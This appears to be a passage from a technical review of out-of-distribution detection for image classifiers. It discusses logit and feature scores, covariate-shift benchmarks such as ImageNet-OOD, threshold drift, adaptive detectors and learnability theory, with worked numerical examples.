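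The best near-OOD result, 69.7%, came from combining AugMix training with SHE, a score that takes the dot product of the input's feature vector and the average feature vector of the predicted class. Training on AugMix's altered images presumably makes the features less sensitive to changes in appearance. On far-OOD, however, SHE's result with AugMix was 83.1%, almost the same as without it. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) found that ASH-S did best on the full-spectrum tests among methods that alter activations.

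Models trained on images and text have the same weakness. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the AUROC of CLIP-based detectors was more than 20% lower when the known images came from ImageNet-C than from ImageNet-1K. Tuning CLIP on a few ordinary photographs per class widened the gap between ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, probably because the tuned model depended more on how those photographs looked.

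Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that the energy scores of shifted images of known classes overlapped heavily with those of unknown images, both for an ordinary classifier and for CLIP. They therefore learn one set of text prompts for the known classes and another for unknown inputs. They train the second set on artificial feature vectors that are unlikely for any known class. The detector compares the energy from the two sets, so an image that matches neither set well can still count as familiar if it matches the known classes better.

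### Why blur or a new style lowers the top logit

Many of the features that raise a class's logit respond to fine detail. Suppose the "dog" logit is the sum of three features that respond to fur, ears and muzzle. A sharp photograph of a dog activates them at 4, 3 and 3, for a logit of 10. Blurring the photograph lowers the first two activations to 1 and 2, and the logit falls to 6. A sharp photograph of a horse, an unknown class, might activate the features at 3, 1 and 2, which also adds up to 6, so no threshold on the largest logit can accept the blurred dog and flag the horse.

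A line drawing has a similar effect because it keeps the outline but removes the fur. The familiarity hypothesis would predict this. If a low logit means that familiar features are missing, the detector can't distinguish a new object from a bad picture of a familiar one.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) measured how far such changes move the features from the training distribution, using the cosine distance (one minus the cosine). For ImageNet-R, the distance rose from 0.04 at an earlier layer of the network to 0.34 at the last, and for the most severe corruptions in ImageNet-C, it rose from 0.07 to 0.38. ImageNet-V2 moved the features much less. The feature vectors of familiar pictures point roughly towards their class's weights, so a large change in direction will usually lower the correct logit.

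An image's familiarity score can drop even when the classifier stays confident. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a known class. A ResNet-50 still classified it correctly, and its confidence fell only from about 100% to 98%. Before the zoom, MSP, energy, ViM and ReAct all ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of a set of unknown images. Afterwards, MSP still ranked it above 95.3% of them, but energy ranked it above only 83.7%, ViM 61.6% and ReAct 61.4%.

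The change in energy must come from the top logit, because the only other part of the score, the logarithm of the top probability, changes by just 0.02 when the probability goes from 1 to 0.98. MSP hardly changed because the top logit was still far enough above the others to keep the top probability close to 1.

Some of the sensitivity exists before a network is trained. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran seven detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. No image is familiar to such a network, so the detectors should have performed at chance. They did on new classes, but they scored severely blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ones, and noisy images as more familiar. Simple image statistics can therefore move the scores even when a network has learned no classes. The test doesn't explain how a trained classifier behaves, because training must change this pattern considerably.

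Deliberately altering an input too slightly for a person to notice can also change the scores, and Zhang and colleagues note that such attacks easily compromise existing detectors.

### New classes without a new look

Like FI-ImageNet-1k, ImageNet-OOD is meant to keep detectors from benefiting from differences in how the known and unknown images were collected. Its 31,807 images, in 637 classes, all come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

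Most of the work went into choosing classes that are clearly new:

1. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky removed the known classes, along with every broader or narrower category. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes the known class "ice cream".
2. They removed all living things, because WordNet sorts them inconsistently. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but WordNet doesn't list cattle under it.
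3. They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as variants of known ones. A network trained only on dogs and vehicles may have learned "animal" and "vehicle", in which case a cat is arguably a familiar animal with a new look.
4. They spent 20 hours removing classes that people can't tell apart in photographs, such as violas and violins, and six more hours checking individual images.

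The table below gives AUROCs averaged over 13 convolutional networks. In the first two columns, the known images are ordinary ImageNet photographs and the unknown ones come from the dataset named. In the last three, the known images are shifted and the unknown ones come from ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the known classes.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | Known: ImageNet-C | Known: ImageNet-R | Known: Sketch |
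|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 55.5% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 52.3% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 51.5% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| MaxCosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 55.4% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 51.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 41.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 39.7% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

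On OpenImage-O, ASH-B beats MSP by 5.5 points, ViM by 4.3 and the maximum logit by 3.3. On ImageNet-OOD, MaxCosine has the largest lead over MSP, at 0.9 points, and ASH-B does slightly worse than MSP. When the known images are drawings or come from ImageNet-R, every detector scores below chance, and MSP scores highest.

The maximum logit's small lead on ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet photographs that the network misclassified. The maximum logit ranked these higher than MSP did, but ranked the unknown images almost exactly the same. This raises AUROC because the misclassified photographs show known classes, but it doesn't help to catch the network's mistakes. When the detector had to flag misclassified images as well as unknown ones, MSP led by 86.9% to 84.1%.

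ImageNet-OOD may simply be harder than OpenImage-O, which would make all detectors perform similarly on it. To test this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared images that were equally far from ImageNet. They measured distance with a separate network trained without labels, and split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance. At the same distance, energy, ViM and ReAct flagged the restyled known classes in ImageNet-R more readily than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD. This supports the paper's interpretation if the separate network measures both kinds of change on the same scale, which is hard to check.

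The results are also narrower in scope than you would expect from the benchmark's name. The benchmark contains no living things, so it can't test detectors on the fur seals and lorikeets that make near-OOD detection difficult elsewhere. All 13 networks are convolutional. The detectors used their inventors' recommended settings, which may be why ReAct did so badly.

### Should a detector accept a cartoon dog?

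Liang, Hou and colleagues tested LogitGap, which averages the gaps between the top logit and other logits. They tuned CLIP on one or four photographs per ImageNet class, then counted ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A as OOD, whereas the full-spectrum task counts such shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs of known classes that an earlier classifier misclassified.

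The table shows the share of shifted images flagged at a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images. The models were tuned on one photograph per class. CoOp and ID-Like are two ways of tuning CLIP's text prompts.

| Model | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 19.8% | 22.3% | 14.5% |
| CoOp with LogitGap | 20.0% | 24.3% | 17.2% |
| ID-Like | 20.3% | 54.3% | 21.9% |
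| ID-Like with LogitGap | 23.9% | 56.6% | 22.6% |

Liang, Hou and colleagues count the higher numbers as improvements, but in a full-spectrum test the increases would be extra false alarms. The gains were small and not universal. With four photographs per class, LogitGap lowered CoOp's share on ImageNet-R from 21.6% to 20.4%.

Other work is divided in the same way. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C as shifts to detect. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls shifted images of known classes "closed-set OOD" in one variant of its benchmark. Lu and colleagues think it is wrong to put pet dogs and cartoon dogs in separate categories, because both are dogs. Zhang and colleagues agree, and add that if a system refuses to label the images its detector flags, flagging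 shifted images discards correct answers.

The number of correct answers a detector discards by rejecting shifted images depends on how accurately the classifier labels them. The ResNet-50 in the full-spectrum test was 76.2% accurate on ordinary images but 54.4% accurate on ordinary and shifted images combined, which implies an accuracy of about 35% on the shifted images alone. A detector that accepted every shifted image would get a perfect score on them, but the classifier would mislabel almost two thirds of them.

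Whether a detector should flag these changes therefore depends on how the accepted pictures will be used. Someone searching an archive for new kinds of object would want it to ignore blur and style, because a blurry picture of a dog still shows a familiar kind of object. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that a hospital may want such changes flagged. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) suggests that many users would prefer a model that copes with mild shifts to one that flags them.

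A fair test would specify which shifts the classifier can handle and require the detector to accept only those. A single score can't distinguish a blurred picture from one that shows something new, so a user who needs to know which it is would need a second measurement, such as a check of image quality.

### What shift does to a fixed threshold

AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a user will get after the pictures change. Suppose a detector receives 10,000 images, of which 1% are unknown. If it flags 5% of the known images and 40% of the unknown ones, it raises 495 false alarms and 40 correct ones, so 7.5% of its alarms are correct. If the camera then goes slightly out of focus and the detector flags 20% of known images, as CoOp did with ImageNet-R, it raises 1,980 false alarms and only 2% of its alarms are correct.

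The blur would probably lower the scores of unknown images too, so the detector would catch more of them. But even if it caught all 100 unknown images, only 4.8% of its alarms would be correct.

Smaller changes can also raise the false alarm rate. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) set thresholds on training data for a false alarm rate of 10%, using 96 combinations of datasets and networks for images, text and documents. On ordinary test data, the average rate was 19.4%. He attributes this to differences between training and test data in how widely the features vary. Part of the cause may be that the detector had already been fitted to the training data. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave a rate of 10.0%, so spare familiar images are better for setting thresholds than the training set.

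### When some classes become more common

False alarms can also increase when every class looks the same as before but the mix of classes changes. Suppose a detector flags 2% of cats and 8% of ships. If the two are equally common, its false alarm rate is 5%. If ships make up 90% of the pictures, the rate rises to 7.4%.

In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Guarrera, Jin and colleagues found such differences in every classifier they tested. They set one threshold on the maximum logit to accept 95% of familiar images overall. For a CIFAR-10 network, acceptance ranged from 91.2% to 97.5% across the predicted classes. For an ImageNet network, the lowest acceptance rate for any class was 72.9%.

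They set a separate threshold for each predicted class, so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images that receive that label. With these thresholds, the detector accepted 90.0% of the familiar images for the worst ImageNet class. The change works with any score and needs only the classifier's outputs. But on ImageNet, the share of unknown images that the detector missed rose from 57% to 65%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 39% to 42%, and on CIFAR-100 it fell from 73% to 71%.

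Acceptance rates under class-wise thresholds are probably less stable than reported. On CIFAR-10, they varied between classes by only 0.03 percentage points, but in a fresh sample of 1,000 images per class they would vary by about 0.7 points through chance alone. Guarrera and colleagues therefore seem to have measured acceptance on the same images they used to set the thresholds. They acknowledge that a rare class may have too few images for a meaningful threshold. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so a 5% cut-off depends on two or three of them.

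Class-wise thresholds don't help when the appearance of a class changes. If blur lowers the "dog" logit for every image of a dog, the threshold for "dog" is too high, no matter how common dogs are.

### Adapting while the detector is in use

Some recent detectors adjust themselves to the pictures that arrive. DART, which Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, keeps two reference points in the network's feature space, one for known inputs and one for unknown inputs. It updates them in steps:

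1. Split the first batch into two groups by MSP, at the threshold that best separates them, and average the feature vectors in each group.
2. Score each picture in the next batch by its distances to the two averages, $d_{\text{known}}$ and $d_{\text{unknown}}$.
3. Split that batch by its scores, and move each average part of the way towards its new group.

The familiarity score is

$$1-\frac{d_{\text{known}}}{d_{\text{known}}+d_{\text{unknown}}}$$

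so a picture at distances of 2 and 6 gets 0.75. DART averages this score over several layers, because blur and noise affect different layers, and periodically checks whether the two reference points have swapped places.

Lee and colleagues applied 15 severe corruptions to both the known and the unknown images, whereas the full-spectrum benchmark corrupts only the known ones. With ImageNet as the known data, the average AUROC fell from 86.9% to 72.8% for MSP and from 86.4% to 75.7% for the maximum logit. ViM's fell from 87.6% to 30.3%, presumably because it compares features with directions learned from clean training images. DART's fell only from 96.1% to 89.1%.

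Those batches were half known and half unknown, which makes it much easier to find two groups. Lee and colleagues say that severe imbalance can destabilise DART, but they report that it still works with 1% unknown inputs if the first reference points are good. DART also relies on the unknown inputs resembling one another. Its AUROC was 68.1% when Lee and colleagues mixed all five unknown datasets.

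Balachandran shows how badly self-adjustment can go when unknown inputs are rare. He studied detectors that store the strangest inputs as examples of the unknown and compare later inputs with them. If a batch of 100 contains one unknown picture and the detector stores the strangest ten, at least nine of them are familiar. Similar familiar pictures then look strange too, and the detector stores more of those. In his model, if a share ρ of the stored examples is wrong, the next one is wrong with probability *a* + *b*ρ, and the share settles at

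$$\rho^* = \frac{a}{1-b}$$

When *a* is 0.045, 9% of the examples are wrong if *b* is 0.5, but 90% are wrong if *b* is 0.95. He measured values of *b* just below 1. When unknown inputs were rare and arrived in bursts, such detectors lost an average of 16.3 points of AUROC compared with the same detectors left unchanged, and 11.4 points in a repeat with new random seeds. His fix, judging new examples only against a fixed set of familiar data, stopped the collapse, but the stored examples didn't improve detection.

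He also gives a way to reset the threshold without labels. Suppose the target is 10% false alarms and no more than 500 of 10,000 recent inputs are unknown. If the detector flags the strangest 950, its false alarm rate can't exceed the target, because even if all 950 were familiar, they would be at most 10% of the familiar inputs, which number at least 9,500. The method estimates the number of unknown inputs cautiously and adds a margin for chance. It kept false alarms below 10% in all 1,695 tests where drift had made the old threshold fail, and typically caught about two thirds as many unknown inputs as an ideal threshold would.

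Some loss is unavoidable without labels. Suppose 1,450 of the 10,000 inputs look strange. They might all be familiar inputs whose appearance has drifted, or 500 might be unknown and the other 950 familiar inputs that look just like them. The detector receives the same data either way. To stay within 10% false alarms in the first case, it can flag only 1,000 of the 1,450, so in the second case it catches about 69% of the unknown inputs. Balachandran proves this limit for any method that uses no labels. The limit applies to the worst case; unknown inputs that look different from drifted familiar ones are easier to catch.

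*ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gets the missing labels from a person, who checks every flagged input and a random sample of the accepted ones. If the sample is one in ten, each unknown input found there counts as ten, which gives an unbiased estimate of how many unknown inputs the detector accepts. ASAT uses the labels to update both the score and the threshold, and aims to keep the share of unknown inputs accepted below a limit such as 5%. The guarantee holds while the distributions of known and unknown inputs stay the same. If the unknown inputs change, the share can exceed the limit until the system has enough new labels.

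ASAT uses a fixed set of inputs, collected before use, to estimate how many familiar inputs it accepts, so the estimate would be wrong after the camera went out of focus. The person checking flagged images would also have to check the extra false alarms. In the earlier example, they would label 2,020 flagged images to find 40 unknown ones, in addition to the random sample.

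## Can a classifier's logits answer the question at all?

ASAT needs a person to label inputs because the classifier's training data contains no examples of unknown classes. In *Position*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that without such examples, any detector built on an ordinary classifier is bound to fail, whatever score it uses. An extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, contains the full experiments.

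Their case against logit scores has four steps:

1. Logits express how well each known class fits an input.
2. Doubt about which class fits is different from doubt about whether any class does. A photograph of a desk with a laptop and a mug on it can be familiar even though its correct label is unclear.
3. Training gives a classifier no reason to learn features that separate known classes from unknown ones.
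4. If known and unknown inputs produce the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them. Some errors will therefore remain however good the score is.

A network that separates cars from trucks needs only features that differ between cars and trucks. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network may confidently classify it as a truck. Dogs and trucks are easy to tell apart, but the network was never trained to distinguish them.

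### Confident mistakes and doubtful familiar pictures

Li and colleagues reproduced this failure in small networks. One network, trained on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of only 53.7% on dogs. These examples favour the argument because networks with two or three classes need few features.

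The ImageNet tests are more realistic. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, and human annotators had already listed the valid labels for each photograph. When the known images all had several valid labels and the unknown ones came from ImageNet-OOD, logit scores had an AUROC of only about 60%. The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how common images with several valid labels are. If they made up 20% of the known images, and the AUROC on the other 80% were 85%, the overall AUROC would be 80%.

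A classifier can also make the opposite error and be confident about an unknown image. Logit scores did about as well as guessing on the "striped" pictures in Textures. But some Textures pictures show known classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found a zebra among the striped ones. A network that confidently classifies that picture as a zebra is right, so this result needs repeating without such pictures.

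Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, MSP wrongly accepted an average of 66.5% of the unknown ones. The maximum logit, energy and entropy each averaged over 60%. For four of the networks, including the recent convolutional network ConvNeXt V2-L, the table gives the share of unknown images accepted, first with MSP and then with the maximum logit.

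| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% / 80.4% | 66.2% / 54.4% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% / 71.0% | 55.1% / 46.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% / 68.5% | 54.3% / 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% / 44.8% | 48.0% / 34.4% |

These error rates are high, but they vary a lot between networks. The average includes several small, older networks. With DINOv2, the maximum logit accepted fewer than half of the unknown images.

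The evidence against logit scores from language tasks is weaker than the error rates suggest. Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The logit scores accepted 95% to 96% of the examples from a second dataset, SNLI, which is no better than chance at this threshold. But SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI and differs only in that its sentences come from image captions. Under the usual label rule this is covariate shift, so accepting the examples is correct. QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, is a better test because the task is different. The paper reports an error rate above 92% for QNLI in its text, but 83% to 88% in its table.

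### Does a linear probe bound every detector?

To estimate the error that no score could remove, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, on last-layer features from known and unknown images, then tested it on held-out images from the same datasets. They use "irreducible error" to mean the gap between the probe's AUROC and 100%. On ImageNet-OOD, this gap was over five points even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the largest network they tested.

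However, a linear probe doesn't limit what other detectors can do. Suppose a network has one feature *h*, a cat logit of *h* and a truck logit of −*h*. Cats have *h* = 3, trucks have *h* = −3 and unknown objects have *h* = 0.

| Picture | *h* | Largest logit |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 3 |
| truck | −3 | 3 |
| unknown object | 0 | 0 |

A linear probe's score either rises or falls steadily with *h*, so its scores for the unknown objects lie between its scores for the cats and the trucks. With equal numbers of cats and trucks, the probe's AUROC is 50%, while the largest logit's is 100%.

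A real network has hundreds of features, which give a probe far more ways to separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, and on ImageNet-OOD the probe beat every detector that Li and colleagues compared it with. But its errors show only what one linear probe missed. A nonlinear probe might make fewer errors with the same features, and a detector that uses earlier layers or the pixels has information that the last layer may have lost.

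Another experiment suggests that networks often have useful features that detectors can't pick out. Li and colleagues used both known and unknown images to choose the main directions of variation in the features, then ran the Mahalanobis detector on those directions alone. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average across four networks. For the two vision transformers, it closed nearly all the gap to the probe. But directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so a user would have to know in advance what kind of unknown input to expect.

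In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran responds to this argument by measuring a similar gap on images, text and documents. He compared a linear reader trained with labels for known and unknown inputs with detectors fitted only to known ones. The gap in AUROC was 0.1 points for CIFAR-10 against house numbers and between 2 and 10 points for most near-OOD tests, but it reached 29 points when the unknown class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware. His detectors used features and their response to small changes in the network, not logits, but the results suggest that never seeing unknown inputs usually lowers AUROC only modestly.

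He also explains why the gap exists. Suppose the unknown inputs lie two units from the average known input, after rescaling the features so that known inputs vary equally in every direction. A Mahalanobis detector performs equally well whichever direction they lie in, because it measures only distance. A detector trained on labelled unknown inputs can use the direction they lie in and ignore the others.

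In one of his tests, the Mahalanobis detector beat the linear reader by 94.0% to 91.8%. The detector used the network's features, while the reader used a summary of how those features responded to added noise. A probe's result therefore applies only to the representation it uses.

### Do logits express only doubt about the class?

The first two steps of the argument describe MSP and entropy well, but not every logit score. ExCeL gives vectors A and D very different scores although both indicate equal uncertainty about the class, so class rank signatures measure something other than that uncertainty. The maximum logit also measures something else if a low value means that familiar features are missing.

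These scores instead measure whether an output is typical of known inputs. Li and colleagues make a similar objection to feature-based detectors, that an atypical input need not come from another distribution and an unknown input can look typical. The third step of their argument still applies, because a dog that activates a network's truck features will probably also get the runner-up classes typical of a truck. But Li and colleagues didn't test rank signatures or LogitGap, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how often those scores fail.

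The third step also becomes weaker as the number of known classes grows. A network with 1,000 classes needs many more features than one that separates cars from trucks, and some of those features will also help with unknown classes. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that MSP's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose almost linearly with accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pre-training data mattered more. Some of the best networks had trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the supposedly unknown classes in ImageNet-OOD, so their results are weak evidence of how well they detect new objects.

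### Hybrids, ensembles and outliers

Li and colleagues tested several proposed remedies. They first added the normalised scores of MSP and a Mahalanobis detector, which helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM was also inconsistent. Later hybrids such as CORE have done better, but no hybrid can distinguish known from unknown inputs if their features are identical.

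Ensembles and Bayesian networks address a different part of the problem, because they can separate two kinds of doubt. They average the predictions of several networks, or of one network with several possible sets of weights. The entropy *H* of the averaged prediction then splits into two terms:

$$H(\text{average prediction}) = \text{average of } H(\text{each prediction}) + \text{disagreement}$$

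Suppose two networks each give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5. The entropy is 0.69 and the disagreement is zero, so the picture is ambiguous. If one network gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but 0.37 of the 0.69 is disagreement, which might mean the picture is unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues object that disagreement measures how little the networks have learned about the known classes. With unlimited training data, only one set of weights would remain plausible, so the disagreement would disappear even though unknown inputs would still exist. They tested this by fitting a Bayesian final layer to fixed ResNet-18 features, with airplanes, dogs and trucks as the known classes. As the training set grew, detection got worse, until it was almost the same as with an ordinary final layer.

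The objection is less convincing for whole networks, and Li and colleagues didn't test an ensemble of them. Unlimited training pictures of cats and ships would determine a network's answers on cats and ships, but not on teapots. Two networks with the same training loss could classify every teapot differently, one as a cat and the other as a ship. Whether separately trained networks actually disagree on teapots depends on their design and training.

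Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that outlier exposure improved detection on most of the unknown-class datasets, but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered the classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. They argue that the network remains unsuited to the task because it can still assign inputs only to the known classes.

That last argument is too strong. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that many methods trained on outliers estimate combinations of the same few quantities, and for outlier exposure the calculation is short. If the training penalty has the same weight as the ordinary loss, the ideal top probability is

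$$p(\text{in} \mid x)\,\max_k p(k \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1-p(\text{in} \mid x)}{K}$$

$p(\text{in} \mid x)$ is the probability that a training picture like *x* comes from a known class rather than the outliers. With five classes, a picture that is equally likely to be either, but would be a cat with probability 0.98 if known, gets a top-class probability of 0.49 + 0.10 = 0.59. The known-class probabilities can therefore depend on how likely the picture is to be known, as measured against the training outliers. The score still can't separate this picture from a known one whose top class has a probability of 0.59.

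Giving the network an extra "unknown" class avoids that confusion, but the result still depends on the outliers used in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice.

### What would the right question require?

Li and colleagues want detectors to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, this probability ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio $p(x \mid \text{out})/p(x \mid \text{in})$. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend this kind of likelihood ratio as a principled score.

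The ratio depends on what the unknown inputs are like. In an example from the extended paper, known inputs are numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and unknown inputs are drawn from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knows only the first curve might flag numbers far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Someone who knows both curves would flag only high numbers, which gives 92.1%.

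If the unknown inputs were centred on −2 instead, flagging high numbers would give an AUROC of 7.9%, while flagging distance from 0 would still give 85.5%. Without information about the unknown inputs, distance from 0 is the more sensible choice, though it doesn't answer the question that Li and colleagues pose. Nobody can answer that question from known data alone, so every detector relies on an assumption about unknown inputs. MSP's assumption is that the classifier gives no class a high probability on such inputs. The experiments show that this assumption often fails, but they don't show that another score could work without any assumption about unknown inputs.

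### When doubt about the class is useful

Class doubt may be the right signal if the aim is to avoid wrong answers. Any answer about an unknown class is wrong, so the probability that the classifier's answer is right is

$$p(\text{right} \mid x) = p(\text{in} \mid x)\,\max_k p(k \mid x, \text{in})$$

if its class probabilities are accurate. MSP estimates the second factor, and a perfect detector of new classes would supply the first. A picture with factors of 0.9 and 0.6 is as likely to get a wrong answer as one with factors of 0.6 and 0.9, although the second is much more likely to show something new.

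Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs, of which 900 belong to known classes and 100 to new ones. It classifies 810 of the known inputs correctly and 90 incorrectly. A perfect detector of new classes flags only the 100 new inputs, so 90 of the remaining 900 answers (10%) are wrong. A detector based on doubt about the class might flag 70 of the new inputs, 60 of the misclassified known ones and 40 of the correctly classified ones. It is worse at detecting new classes, but only 60 of the remaining 830 answers (7.2%) are wrong.

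Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky call the two aims new-class detection and failure detection. MSP beat the maximum logit at failure detection. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examines classifiers trained on partly wrong labels and finds that their low-confidence mistakes on known classes overlap with unknown inputs. This overlap does little harm if a person will check every flagged picture anyway, but a biologist looking for new species would have to sort through many misclassified pictures of familiar ones. Measuring uncertainty about the class helps with neither aim when the network confidently classifies a dog as a truck.

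### Confidence far from the training data

Some of these failures may be unavoidable for inputs far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes a ReLU network as confident as you like.

ReLU networks divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. If we keep multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes along a straight line:

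$$z_k(\alpha x) = s_k\,\alpha + c_k$$

As α grows, the logit with the largest slope $s_k$ eventually becomes the largest, and the gap between it and the others keeps growing. Suppose the cat logit is 0.2α + 1 and the dog logit is 0.1α + 3. At α = 1, the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.87. At α = 100, the logits are 21 for "cat" and 13 for "dog", and the network gives "cat" a probability of more than 0.999.

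The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same linear weights within a region and that inputs can grow without limit. The first assumption very likely holds in a trained network, but pixel values are bounded, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues still found that moderate scaling was enough to make networks confident about random noise. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. When they clipped the scaled noise back to valid pixel values, the networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the images.

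The theorem concerns softmax confidence, not the largest logit. If two logits were −α and −2α, then as α grew, the top probability would approach 1 while the largest logit fell without limit, so the maximum logit would flag the input. But ordinary training tends to keep the average logit nearly constant. In such a network, the largest logit rises as its lead over the others grows, so the maximum logit fails to flag the input, as MSP does.

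Some classifiers don't become overconfident far from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points, so all the logits approach zero far from the data and the probabilities become equal. Hein and colleagues also trained ReLU networks to give even probabilities on noise, including noise altered to make the network as confident as possible. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, this raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%. It didn't improve the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images (85.6% before and 85.2% after), so overconfidence far from the data seems to be a separate problem from near-OOD detection.

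### When is detection learnable?

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked when any method could come with a guarantee. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the error of some method trained only on known data approaches the lowest that its family of detectors allows. The method must do this at a guaranteed rate for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration.

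One obstacle is overlap between known and unknown inputs. Suppose 20% of known inputs and 20% of unknown inputs are the same blurred picture. If 1% of all inputs are unknown, the best detector accepts the picture as known, and if 99% are unknown, the best detector rejects it. The training data is identical in both cases, so no method can learn the best choice for both. The theorem assumes that the family of detectors contains one that makes no errors on known inputs and another that makes none on unknown inputs. A detector can still be useful when the problem is not learnable. In this example, a detector that accepts all known inputs, including the blurred picture, and rejects everything else catches 80% of unknown inputs with no false alarms.

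Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. Fang and colleagues proved that, for detectors that threshold a neural network's softmax or energy score, detection is learnable across all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, since there are about 10<sup>7398</sup> possible colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. But if any picture outside the training set could be either known or unknown, the training set would in the worst case have to contain most of the known ones, so the guarantee has no practical value.

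Fang and colleagues describe this result as theoretical support for the softmax and energy scores. The support is limited, because the theorem allows a method to choose any sufficiently large network for the detector. It doesn't show that the scores work on a network trained only to classify. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the theory to AUROC and conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

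Detection is easier if known and unknown inputs are at least a fixed distance apart. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) gives a simple method for the case where every unknown input is more than one unit from every known input. The detector accepts anything within one unit of a training example, so it never accepts an unknown input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill in the known region. If that region has a limited size, the same number of examples is enough for every distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable if the two groups don't overlap and the density of either one changes smoothly. A lack of overlap alone isn't enough, even if the required number of examples is allowed to differ between distributions. This result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

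They suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties of this kind. For a logit-based detector, though, the gap has to exist between logits, not just between pictures. In the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, photographs of dogs and cats look different but have almost the same features, so their logits must be almost the same too.
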